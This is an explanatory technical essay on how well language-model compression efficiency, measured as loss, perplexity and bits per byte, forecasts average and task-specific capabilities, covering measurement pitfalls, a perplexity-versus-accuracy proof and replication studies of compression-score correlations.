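# How well compression efficiency forecasts emergent capabilities in language models

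## Compression, prediction and capability forecasts

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. A compression program can use those probabilities to encode a file, and the better they are, the smaller the file. Compression efficiency measures how small the file gets. Developers can measure this from text alone, before anyone has tested whether the model can write working software or help with a cyberattack, which makes it attractive as a forecast. If compression improved in step with ability, developers and governments could estimate early what a new model will be able to do, including abilities that seem to arrive suddenly and abilities that are dangerous.

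The idea has a long history in information theory and is now part of AI policy discussions. In November 2026, Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by a measure of this kind and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, which gives the proposal some weight. Its merit depends first on what the measure is and how much the mathematics behind it guarantees.

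### Why a predictor is also a compressor

Language models handle text in tokens, which are chunks about the size of a word or part of a word. At each position the model spreads a total probability of 1 over all the tokens it knows. Then the actual next token arrives. Its surprisal is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

surprisal = −log₂ p

A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits. A token with probability 1 has 0 bits. Surprisal uses a logarithm because it turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum, so the surprisal of a whole text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

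Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, compresses the text into a file whose length nearly equals that sum. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and cuts it into slices, one for each possible token, each as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the actual token's slice, cuts that slice up according to the model's next predictions, and repeats until the text ends. The last slice is as wide as the probability of the whole text. The encoder then writes a binary fraction that identifies this slice. Each further binary digit halves the region that the fraction describes, so a slice of width w takes about −log₂ w digits.

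*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the string AIXI and a toy model whose only tokens are the letters A, I and X.

| Token | Probability given the letters before it | Surprisal in bits | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 1.15 | 0 to 0.45 |
| I | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| X | 0.35 | 1.51 | 0.2655 to 0.36 |
| I | 0.20 | 2.32 | 0.3222 to 0.3411 |

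The final interval is 0.0189 wide, the product of the four probabilities, and −log₂ 0.0189 is about 5.7 bits. The shortest code that fits entirely inside the interval is 0101010, which has seven digits and covers the numbers from 0.3281 to 0.3359. Storing the four letters at one byte (eight bits) each would take 32 bits.

To recover the text, a decoder needs the code and the same model the encoder used. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 as the encoder did, writes A because the number falls in the slice for A, and repeats the procedure inside that slice. The rounding, from 5.7 bits up to 7 in this example, happens once per file rather than once per token, so the overhead is negligible for a long text.

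If a better model had given the last letter a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.2, that letter's surprisal would have fallen from 2.32 bits to 0.32, and the total from 5.7 to 3.7. The coding method is the same, so the whole reduction comes from better prediction.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Three related numbers measure how well a model predicts text. One is pretraining loss, the average surprisal per token, usually computed with the natural logarithm instead of base 2. Researchers also call it cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate." The model is given the first three words, and its loss on the fourth is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. Averaging this value over all target tokens gives the pretraining loss. For a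 fair measurement, the text must be held out, meaning that the developer kept it out of training and uses it only for measuring.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In the AIXI example, the loss is 0.99 nats, so the perplexity is about 2.7. This means the toy model's average uncertainty was equal to that of an even choice among 2.7 options. Guessing at random from the three-letter alphabet would give a perplexity of 3, so the toy model is only slightly better than guessing.

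Bits per byte is the total surprisal in bits divided by the number of bytes in the raw text. Loss per token is not directly comparable between models, because developers split text into tokens in different ways, but the number of bytes is the same for every model. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, encoded a megabyte of English news from 2026 with Qwen3, a family of open models released a year earlier. The compression program gzip used 3.03 bits per byte. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used 0.80, and the model with 14 billion used 0.60. Results also depend on the text, so a figure means little unless the text is named. The same 14-billion-parameter model used 1.87 bits per byte on *Finnegans Wake*, James Joyce's novel in a private language of puns.

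These compression figures leave out the size of the model, which the decoder also needs. With the weights counted, Greene finds that the smallest Qwen3 model uses about 4,800 bits per byte of news. Delétang and colleagues found the same problem with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 percent of its original size, but with the weights included the total was about 14,000 percent. One remedy is for the encoder and decoder to start with identical untrained models and train them identically as the text is transmitted, so that the weights never have to be sent. The length of the file is then the sum of the losses during training, which is the area under the training curve. Forecasters mostly ignore the weights because they are interested in how well a model predicts rather than in saving disk space, and testing on held-out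 text already guards against a model that has merely memorized its training data.

### Training, testing and thresholds

In pretraining, a developer adjusts a model's weights to lower its average surprisal, or loss, over a very large body of text, which produces a base model. As Delétang and colleagues point out, lowering this loss and shortening the compressed file are the same objective, so developers who train language models in the usual way are also training compressors.

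Post-training is any training after pretraining, such as practice at following instructions, or reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An emergent capability is an ability that stronger models have and weaker models lack, and that the weaker models' scores did not predict. Researchers disagree about how many of these apparent jumps in ability are real and how many result from how the tests are scored. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a developer's own safety framework requires stronger safeguards.

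### The argument from compression to intelligence

The mathematical half of the argument comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon defined the entropy of a message source as the average surprisal of its messages under their true probabilities. He proved that no code can use fewer bits than this on average, though codes can come as close to it as one likes. A language model's loss is the entropy of the text plus a penalty for the gap between its predicted probabilities and the true ones, and training can reduce only the penalty.

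Shannon then tried to estimate the entropy of English. If all 26 letters were equally likely, it would be 4.7 bits per letter. Accounting for letter frequencies lowers this to 4.14, pair frequencies to 3.56, and triple frequencies to about 3.3. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon went further by having a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter. The subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly on the first try, with most of the errors at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in several ways. An identical twin who made the same guesses could rebuild the passage from a record of the mistakes alone, so the record is a compressed copy. Given the 100 preceding letters, the subject was right on the first try in 80 cases out of 100, and Shannon put the entropy at roughly one bit per letter. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*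 (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives the bounds of that estimate as 0.6 and 1.3 bits.

Knowledge of words, grammar, idiom and subject matter filled the gap between 3.3 bits and one. Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, drew the strong conclusion that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. In the same year the computer scientist Marcus Hutter put up prize money for compressing Wikipedia. The FAQ of the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* argues for the link between compression and understanding with a passage about markup languages from which Hutter has removed twelve words. Matching patterns of letters recovers a few of them. Grammar gives "represented", a grasp of counting gives "two", and only someone who knows the field will think of "SGML". Each piece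 of understanding raises the probability of a missing word and so shortens the file.

Hutter's theory extends beyond text. Someone who recognizes a thousand random-looking digits as the digits of π can replace them with a short program and predict the next one. Hutter argues that, in general, the model that minimizes its own length plus the length of the data encoded with it gives the best predictions of future data, and that an agent needs good predictions to act well. Delétang and colleagues, including Hutter, applied this idea to large language models in 2023. They found that Chinchilla, which had trained mainly on text, compressed fragments of photographs better than PNG, the standard image format, and fragments of recorded speech better than FLAC, the standard audio format. (The paper's abstract gives compressed sizes of 43.4 percent of the original for images and 16.4 percent for speech,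 while its results table gives 48.0 and 21.0; Chinchilla compresses better than both formats on either set of figures.) The researchers took this as support for the view that a model that compresses well generalizes well.

### What average code length leaves open

This argument is convincing about the general direction, because text depends on facts, reasoning and intentions, and a predictor that keeps improving will eventually have to capture some of them. But the argument explains why understanding leads to shorter files, while a forecaster needs to infer a particular kind of understanding from a short file. Shannon's theorem doesn't justify that inference, because it concerns an average over everything in the text, and Shannon set meaning aside at the outset as "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

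A large improvement on a rare kind of token can barely change the average loss. Suppose that one token in every thousand is the answer to a hard calculation, and that the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1/1000 to 1/2. The model saves about 9 bits on that token, or 0.009 bits per token averaged over the thousand, so a loss of 2.4 bits per token would fall to 2.391. Slightly better prediction of punctuation could produce the same fall, so the two improvements can't be distinguished from the loss alone.

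The experiments give similar reasons for caution. Delétang and colleagues trained a small model, with 3.2 million parameters, only on Wikipedia. It easily beat gzip on Wikipedia text but more than doubled the size of image data, so compressing one kind of material well did not make it a good general compressor. Comparisons between different kinds of compressor are even less reliable. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists a September 2024 entry by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll that compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 110.8 megabytes, including the decompressor. The 1-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla needed about 113 megabytes for the same file, not counting its weights, though it was at a disadvantage because it saw only 2,048 bytes at a time. Few people would infer from the similar file sizes that the two programs have similar abilities.

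Compression is only loosely linked even to the abilities closest to prediction. Delétang and colleagues write that there is "no strong guarantee" that good compression leads to good generated text, because small errors accumulate as a model continues from its own output. They add that, in practice, lower loss has often gone with better writing. Raschka likewise stresses that log-perplexity measures prediction rather than success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it tracks real-world performance. There may well be a regular relation between compression and capability, but it would be an empirical one, to be trusted only if it predicts results that were not used to fit it.

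### Three questions for a forecaster

How well compression forecasts capabilities depends on whether one wants to predict a model's average ability, its score on one task, or when some model will cross a threshold. These questions are easy to confuse, and a good answer to one can be a bad answer to another.

Compression efficiency is more likely to forecast a model's average ability than its ability at a particular task, because loss averages over many kinds of text and an overall score averages over many kinds of task. A model that is unexpectedly weak at chemistry and unexpectedly strong at translation may still have the overall score expected from its loss. To check this, one can rank models by loss and see whether their overall scores follow the same order, and how far individual models stray from it.

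There is no such cancellation with a single task. The forecaster must fit a curve relating loss to that task's score using weaker models, then extend it to a stronger model that does not exist yet. If every existing model scores zero, there is no slope to extend, which is exactly when an emergent capability would come as a surprise.

Predicting when a model will cross a threshold requires a forecast of how fast loss will fall, a relation between loss and the dangerous ability, an allowance for what post-training will add, and a decision about what level of ability counts as dangerous. An error in predicted ability that would hardly change a ranking of models could move the forecast date by months. If the date is too late, the model may be in use before its safeguards are in place, whereas a date that is too early only means that the developer prepares them before they are needed.

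## Measuring compression so that models can be compared

Any forecast from compression starts with a measured loss, so an error in the loss carries into the forecast. To measure the loss, a researcher has to choose the text, how much of the preceding text the model may see at each step, and which version of the model to use. Researchers who choose differently can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

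### Converting loss per token to bits per byte

Developers usually report loss in nats per token. A nat is the unit of surprisal that comes from using the natural logarithm, and it equals about 1.44 bits. The conversion is:

bits per byte = loss in nats per token ÷ (bytes per token × ln 2)

Dividing a model's loss per token by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it from nats to bits, and dividing that by the average number of bytes per token gives bits per byte. The average has to come from the test text itself, because a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) produces longer tokens for some kinds of text than for others.

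Here is the calculation for two imaginary models that read the same file of a million bytes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in nats per token | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Tokens in the file | 250,000 | 312,500 |
| Total surprisal in nats | 500,000 | 531,250 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Model B compresses the file worse than Model A, even though its loss per token is lower. Its tokens are shorter, so each one is easier to predict, but it has to predict 25% more of them. Perplexity per token also ranks the models in the wrong order, at 7.4 for A and 5.5 for B.

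Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Comparing perplexity per token directly would therefore put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is not hard. The formula supports this, provided that each developer also publishes its bytes per token.

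The same problem exists when comparing models from one company. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a concern that the company's published loss curve may not correct for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means longer tokens and a higher loss per token, so an uncorrected curve would probably understate the progress between the two models.

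Marin, an open project for developing language models, has software that avoids the problem. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis* describes how each model splits the same documents with its own tokenizer, and the software then maps the token losses back onto the documents' bytes. A researcher can then see which model has the lower loss, both overall and on particular stretches of text.

Some researchers use bits per character instead of bits per byte. The two figures are almost equal for English, since nearly every character takes one byte. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so the figure per character for Chinese text is about three times the figure per byte.

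### Choosing the text

Even after the units are converted, losses measured on different texts are not fully comparable. In December 2026, Anthropic published its loss curve beside OpenAI's. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warned that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company measured loss on its own data (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

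Testing models on the same text still gives only a partial view of how well they compress language. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected to the habit of testing on a single held-out collection and assuming that the result carries over to other kinds of language. Their benchmark, Paloma, measures models on 546 domains of English and code, including the top 100 communities on Reddit, and samples the domains evenly so that the large ones do not dominate the results. The breakdown by domain shows whether a better average reflects broad improvement or a gain on one kind of text, though a forecaster may still want a single number. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, instead matched each text to the ability they wanted to study, for example using code to study coding.

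The text also has to be new to the model. A model can memorize passages that appeared often in its training data, and then it gives each next token a probability close to 1. Suppose a model needs 0.70 bits per byte on unfamiliar text and 0.10 on memorized text. If 5 percent of the test text leaked into its training data and was memorized, its measured average will be 0.67, and a reader will mistake the difference for better prediction.

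Developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't check directly whether test text leaked into it. Huang and colleagues therefore used the newest text available when they ran their experiments. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using only test text from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Recent text reduces the risk of leaks but doesn't remove it, because new web pages and code often copy old ones. Text that was new in 2024 may also well be in a 2026 model's training data, so comparing old and new models fairly requires measuring the old ones again on newer text.

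Private text is less likely to leak into training data. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI used held-out code from its own codebase for the 13 models on its curve. Nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement, however.

A harder problem is that the test text can suit one developer's mix of training data. A model trained on a lot of code will predict code well, even if it is no better than its rivals at anything else. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) uses ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss to compare small models trained on public datasets from different years, even though the results are noisier. The philosopher Toby Ord raised a similar worry about OpenAI's curve, because the test text is code and recent models train with more emphasis on code. Raschka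 also lists the share of code in the training mix as a possible source of pretraining gains.

Ivanov checked how much this matters by measuring loss on three mixtures, one of web text, one of code and one of miscellaneous material, each made from three datasets. The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and Ivanov's main result hardly changed with the choice of mixture, though the agreement was not always as good on single datasets. These results are reassuring about recent general-purpose models, which are all trained on broad data. They don't settle the matter for Patel and Han's models, each trained on one year's corpus, because a resemblance between that corpus and the test text could easily outweigh a difference in quality. They also don't settle it for OpenAI's curve, which covers closed models, a longer period and a single source of text.

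A small held-out sample also makes the measurement less precise, because documents vary widely in how predictable they are. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small. If the bits per byte of individual documents have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a standard error of 0.03 over 100 documents and 0.003 over 10,000. Comparing two models on the same documents usually gives a smaller error, because a difficult document raises the loss of both. However, adding more documents from the same source will not correct a bias in that source.

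### How much context the model sees

A model predicts text better when it has more of the preceding text as context. For example, a character's name is easier to predict on the fiftieth page of a novel than on the first. The same model will therefore compress a long book better with 100,000 tokens of context than with 1,000.

Huang and colleagues gave every model a window of 1,900 tokens. They chose a short window because their benchmark tasks were also short, and they wanted the models to have similar amounts of information when compressing text and when doing the tasks. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to forecast performance on long software projects should measure loss with long contexts.

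How a researcher splits a long text also affects the measured compression. The simplest method is to split it into separate blocks, but the model then predicts the start of each block with almost no context, which raises the average loss. Huang and colleagues used a sliding window instead. With a window of 1,900 tokens that advances 500 tokens at a time, for instance, the researcher counts only the last 500 predictions in each window, each with at least 1,400 tokens of context. This takes more computation because the model reads most of the text several times.

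Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, cut each sample off at 1,024 tokens and left the first token out of the count, since most models need at least one token of context before they can predict anything. A token limit doesn't treat models quite equally, because the amount of text it covers depends on the tokenizer. With the tokenizers in the example above, 1,024 tokens cover 4,096 bytes of text for Model A and about 3,277 for Model B. Model A therefore gets more text, and the two models are scored on different passages. A limit in bytes would avoid both problems.

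### Which version of the model

Compression comparisons should use base models, because post-training changes the probabilities that the test measures. A model trained to answer questions helpfully assigns more probability to text in the form of questions and answers, and may assign less to an ordinary web page than it did before. Huang and colleagues say that such a model is no longer a general-purpose compressor. Its loss on raw text can get worse while it becomes more useful, so comparing one company's base model with another's post-trained model would be misleading.

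*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) likewise describes pretraining loss as a measure of the raw model that does not depend on reinforcement learning. This keeps the effects of later training out of the measurement, but a forecast has to account separately for whatever the model gains after pretraining. Outsiders also have to rely on developers for the measurement, because developers seldom release the base versions of their strongest models.

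Compression scores also depend on temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities. Developers often recommend a temperature that makes generated text read better. That value is not the right one for measuring how well a model estimates probabilities, so Yuan and colleagues left the temperature at 1 for every model.

### The unknown floor

A measured loss combines the entropy of the text, which no predictor can remove, with the penalty for the model's errors. The entropy comes from details that the earlier text doesn't determine, such as a stranger's surname or a randomly generated password. Separating the entropy from the penalty would require the true probabilities of the text, which nobody has, as both Huang and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

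Claims about remaining progress are weak because they depend on an assumed floor, the lowest loss any model could reach. Suppose a new model lowers the loss from 0.80 bits per byte to 0.70. It has removed half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only a fifth if the floor is 0.30.

Old estimates for English don't help much in judging how close a model is to perfect compression. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Greene tested matches the lower end of Shannon's range, but Shannon used a different text and a reduced alphabet, and allowed his readers only a limited context.

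Another approach is to plot loss against the computing power used in training, fit a curve that levels off, and treat the loss where it levels off as the floor. But this estimate depends on the type of curve and on how far it is extrapolated beyond the data. It may also include loss from real patterns that models of the current design never learn, in which case a better design could go below it.

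Forecasters do not need to know the floor to rank models, because it is the same for all models tested on the same text with the same context. It matters when a forecast extends well beyond existing models, because a fixed improvement in bits per byte gets harder to achieve as the loss approaches the floor, and no one can say in advance where the slowdown will start.

### Lower perplexity does not guarantee greater accuracy

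Careful measurement can reduce all the problems described so far except the floor. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) found a limit that remains even when the measurement is perfect. They proved that a model can get an answer wrong while its perplexity on that answer is arbitrarily close to the perplexity of a correct one.

The proof concerns a copying task in which the model reads a string of zeros and ones, then a stop symbol, and must reproduce the string. The researchers assume a decoder-only Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with a method of tracking word order that satisfies a technical condition called compactness, as most common methods do. They also assume that the model always writes its most probable token, that no probability reaches zero, and that there is some infinite string whose opening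 segments the model can copy confidently, however long they are.

An earlier theorem shows that, in models of this kind, changing one symbol in a long enough input barely changes the output probabilities. So a model that confidently copies a long string of 0s will also wrongly write a 0 in place of the only 1 in an almost identical string. If the model gave the 1 a probability of 1/1000, this error adds 6.9 nats to the total loss, which raises the average over 1,000 symbols by only 0.007 nats. The error's effect on the average shrinks toward zero as the string gets longer.

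Veličković and colleagues saw this in a small model they trained on copying and in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the odd one out correctly collapsed while the perplexities of the two strings converged. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of the line too early.

Averaging is only part of the trouble, because perplexity also depends on how confident a model is. To isolate this effect, the researchers consider a model that chooses between two answers, is right a fraction *a* of the time, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability *c*:

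log-perplexity = −*a* ln *c* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *c*)

A model that is right 80 percent of the time and gives its choices a probability of 0.8 has a log-perplexity of 0.50. One that is right 90 percent of the time but gives its choices a probability of 0.999 has a log-perplexity of 0.69, because each confident mistake adds a lot to the average. The first model therefore has the better perplexity, although the second is more accurate. In the paper's calculations, many increases in confidence improve perplexity only if accuracy also rises by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

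To test how often this happens in practice, the researchers used parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They trained a model on strings of up to 16 symbols and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of familiar length, copies with lower log-perplexity were more accurate (correlation −0.94). On strings of 128 symbols, copies with lower log-perplexity were, if anything, less accurate (correlation +0.31). The copy that was most accurate on the long strings had one of the worst perplexities.

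These are toy tasks, and the proof shows that misleading cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are. Loss and ability could still be closely related across large models with broad training. The parity result suggests caution when a task differs a lot from what the model was trained on. This is a problem for forecasting new capabilities, since many of the interesting ones involve such tasks.

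### Compression relative to computing cost

Bits per byte takes no account of what a prediction costs. A huge model and a small one may be far apart in compression, and the small one may still be the better piece of engineering. Yuan and colleagues, who work at China Telecom, proposed a measure of efficiency that they call information capacity:

information capacity = (bits saved per token + offset) ÷ log₂(operations per token)

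The bits saved are the original size of an average token minus its size after compression. The operations are the arithmetic steps the model carries out for each token. The offset is a negative constant, fixed for each test text, that gives models of different sizes in the same series nearly the same value. Without it, the value falls steadily as models in a series get larger.

In the earlier example, Model A's average token is 4 bytes, or 32 bits, and compresses to 2.9 bits, a saving of 29.1 bits. Adding the offset of −24 that the researchers use for their mixed text gives a numerator of 5.1. If the model needs 2³⁴ operations per token (about 17 billion), the denominator is the base-2 logarithm of that number, 34, and the model's information capacity is 0.15. Model B saves only 23.1 bits per token, so with the same offset and operations its information capacity is slightly below zero. The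 two models differ by only 6 percent in bits per byte, and most of the gap in information capacity comes from the length of their tokens. The researchers intend this, since longer tokens mean fewer steps to process a text, but it makes information capacity a poor substitute for bits per byte.

Yuan and colleagues measured 56 open models on five collections of text. The value varied little within a series, so they could use one model's value to predict how well a model of another size would compress. Some of this constancy comes from the offset, which they chose to keep the value constant, but it is still informative that one offset works for several series. The choice of test text is less convincing. Two collections come from educational web corpora that other developers built for training language models, so some of the models may have been trained on the test text. A third consists of code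 generated by GPT-4o and a Llama model, which could give related models an advantage.

The measure is most useful for forecasting when a developer has trained a small model and wants to know what a larger one in the same series will achieve. Developers can't use it to judge which of two unrelated models is more capable, because a small model can match or beat a much stronger one on it.

### A checklist for published figures

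Anyone who meets a compression figure in a paper or a company announcement can judge it with a few questions:

- Is it in bits per byte or per character? If it is in nats per token, does the source give the bytes per token?
- Did every model read the same named text, and does that text resemble the work one wants to forecast?
- Does the text date from after the training data of the newest model, and can outsiders obtain it?
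- How large is the sample, and is the difference between the models larger than the margin of error?
- Did all the models see the same amount of context, preferably counted in bytes?
- Are they all base models?
- If the source says how much progress remains, what floor does it assume?

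## Testing whether average ability rises in line with compression

Average ability should be the easiest thing to forecast from compression, since unexpected results on individual tasks partly cancel out. Testing this requires many models, a fair compression measurement for each, and scores on the same benchmarks. Huang and colleagues assembled this data in 2024 and found that scores rose almost linearly as compression improved. Later studies also find that the two rise together, but they differ on whether the relationship is linear, and some have found models that compress equally well but differ widely in ability.

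### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

The 2024 study covers 31 public base models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. Nineteen are general-purpose models such as Llama 2 and Mistral, nine specialize in code and three in mathematics. In three areas of ability, the researchers plotted each model's average benchmark score against the bits per character it needed to compress recent text from the same area.

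| Area | Text | Benchmarks | Models in the fit | Correlation | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 5 | 19 | −0.935 | 1.9 |
| Coding | Python code from GitHub | 3 | 28 | −0.937 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | 4 | 19 | −0.953 | 3.1 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that all the models lay exactly on a falling line, so that fewer bits always went with higher scores. The line accounts for 88 percent of the variation in coding scores, a share found by squaring the correlation. The typical error is the root mean square of the distances between the models' scores and the line. Across the three areas, the correlation averaged −0.93 and the error averaged 3.1 points.

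The published coding results give this line:

score = 102 − 241 × bits per character

So an improvement of 0.01 bits per character goes with about 2.4 more points.

Some of Huang and colleagues' choices strengthened the linear relationship. They compared each skill with compression of related text, and the correlation was much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages. They also changed the format of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. The usual version shows the model four options, but they hid the options and counted whichever answer the model found most probable. On this version Falcon-7B scores 41.9 percent and Yi-6B 45.8, as one would expect from their similar compression (0.649 and 0.638 bits per character). With the options shown, Falcon-7B scores 27.7 percent, barely better than guessing, and Yi-6B scores 64.0. The researchers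 suspect that some developers had tuned their models to multiple-choice exams. Even if they are right, forecasts of these two models' usual exam scores based on compression would have been badly wrong.

In mathematics, they left out three Qwen models because these models predicted even the hardest words in two of the benchmarks suspiciously well, which suggests that the questions were in their training data. Excluding the models makes sense for studying ability, but a forecaster can't know in advance which developers will train on benchmark questions. With the three models included, the published figures give a correlation of −0.89 and an error of 5.0 points.

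The study also excludes models too weak to do the tasks. Huang and colleagues say their conclusion may not hold for abilities that have yet to emerge, which are the ones a forecaster would most like to predict.

### What the correlation says about the next model

A very high correlation across models, from the weakest to the strongest, can still be little help in telling similar models apart. In the coding data, compression runs from 0.225 to 0.393 bits per character. Among the nine models between 0.244 and 0.280, the correlation is +0.28, so the better compressors did slightly worse. Nine models are too few to show that the relation reverses, and a different range would give a different correlation. But rival models from leading developers are often this close in compression.

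If two models' scores each miss the fitted line by about 4 points, independently of each other, the difference between their scores will be off by about 5.7 points. Along the line, 5.7 points corresponds to a compression gap of 0.024 bits per character, so a smaller gap is weak evidence about which model codes better.

The 31 models are also not all independent of one another. Seven are Llama 1 or Llama 2 models, and three more are Code Llama models, which Meta built from Llama 2.

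The main limitation is that the researchers fitted each line to all the models at once, leaving none out to test its predictions. Their tables allow a stricter test. A line fitted to only the 17 models that compress Python worst predicts that the other 11 will average 43.0, and they actually average 41.3. The typical error for a single model is 5.3 points. The largest is nearly 10 points, for Jamba, which combines two architectures.

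That is a good result, especially since nearly all of the 17 are general-purpose models and eight of the 11 are coding models. It supports using compression to forecast a group of somewhat stronger models of the same generation. It is much weaker evidence for forecasting a model several generations ahead, because the best compressor among the 11 is only 0.055 bits per character better than the best of the 17.

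### A straight line or a curve

How far compression can forecast ability depends on the shape of the relation between them. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, argued that the linear relation is only part of a curve. When they plotted newer coding models as the 2024 study had, they found no clear correlation. They attributed this partly to the benchmarks, which tested only Python completion, and partly to the difficulty of testing base models fairly.

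The researchers' own benchmark collection, OmniCodeBench, covers many programming languages and four kinds of task: writing code, repairing it, explaining it and reasoning about what it does. They measured compression on GitHub projects created between May and November 2024, after the models' training data ended.

Base models often fail such tests for trivial reasons, such as leaving a placeholder where the code should be. The researchers therefore gave every model a little extra training, which they call format annealing. It uses 4,995 questions and answers in the format of the benchmarks, taken from material the models had probably already seen, so that it teaches the format but adds little knowledge. Training stops once no more than 1 percent of a model's answers on one benchmark are empty. The small model StarCoder2-3B went from 136 empty answers to 1.

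After this training, the logarithm of the average score fell in a straight line as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.956:

ln(score) = a − b × bits per character

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. Each equal improvement in compression multiplies the score by the same factor, so the gains keep getting larger, whereas on a straight line each improvement would add the same number of points.

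A made-up example shows how hard it is to choose between the two shapes. Suppose that all existing models compress code to between 0.30 and 0.25 bits per character, and that scores rise from 30 to 42 over that range. The table extends this trend in three ways, the third of which is an S-shaped curve that can't go below 0 or above 100.

| Bits per character | Straight line | Logarithmic curve | S-shaped curve |
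|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.275 | 36 | 35.5 | 35.8 |
| 0.250 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 0.200 | 54 | 59 | 55 |
| 0.150 | 66 | 82 | 67 |
| 0.100 | 78 | 115 | 78 |

Within the range of the data, the three fits never differ by more than about half a point, which is too little to tell them apart when the typical error is 4 points. Outside that range, the logarithmic curve is 16 points above the straight line at 0.15 bits per character and predicts an impossible score at 0.10. The straight line must also fail somewhere, because the one fitted to the real coding data reaches zero at 0.42 bits per character and predicts negative scores at higher values.

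The case for the logarithmic curve is weaker than its correlation suggests. Xuyang and colleagues report a typical error of 0.057 for the curve and 0.115 for a straight line, but the first figure is in logarithms of the score and the second appears to be in plain scores, so they may not be comparable. The curve also does poorly on the older data. Fitted to the same 17 models as before, it predicts an average of 56.6 for the other 11, 15 points too high, while the straight line was off by less than 2. The curve may still suit the newer models and the broader set of tasks, but it doesn't explain well why the earlier study found a line.

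### Newer models and the effect of size

The largest replication so far, *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, September 2026), measured how well 80 base models, including the recent Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, compress text collected in July 2026. Compression of scientific papers and code had a rank correlation of −0.884 (95 percent interval −0.942 to −0.783) with accuracy on MMLU, this time with the options shown. This shows that the relation has lasted into a new generation of models, but not whether it is a line or a curve, because a rank correlation measures only whether two orderings agree. The result also depends on one old benchmark, and the largest of the 80 models has about 36 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

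One objection is that larger size improves both compression and scores, so compression might add nothing to a forecast that already uses parameter count. Among Tan and colleagues' models, a simple formula based on parameter count alone accounts for 91.5 percent of the variation in compression, which gives this objection some support.

Comparing models of similar size tests whether compression predicts ability beyond what size does. Among the ten models with 6 to 7 billion parameters in the 2024 coding data, the correlation between bits per character and average score is −0.96. Falcon-7B uses 0.393 bits per character and averages 8.5 points, while DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B uses 0.262 and averages 46.6. Compression clearly reflects differences that size does not, and much of this is probably how much code each model was trained on. In knowledge and common sense, where the seven models of this size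 are much closer together, the correlation is −0.81 and depends heavily on one model, Mistral 7B.

Averaging also makes the relation look tighter than it is for any one skill. In mathematics, the typical error is 3.1 points for the average of four benchmarks but 6.8 for the school word problems in GSM8K alone. Xuyang and colleagues likewise found a weaker fit for individual types of coding task than for all types combined, which suggests that forecasts for a single task will be less reliable.

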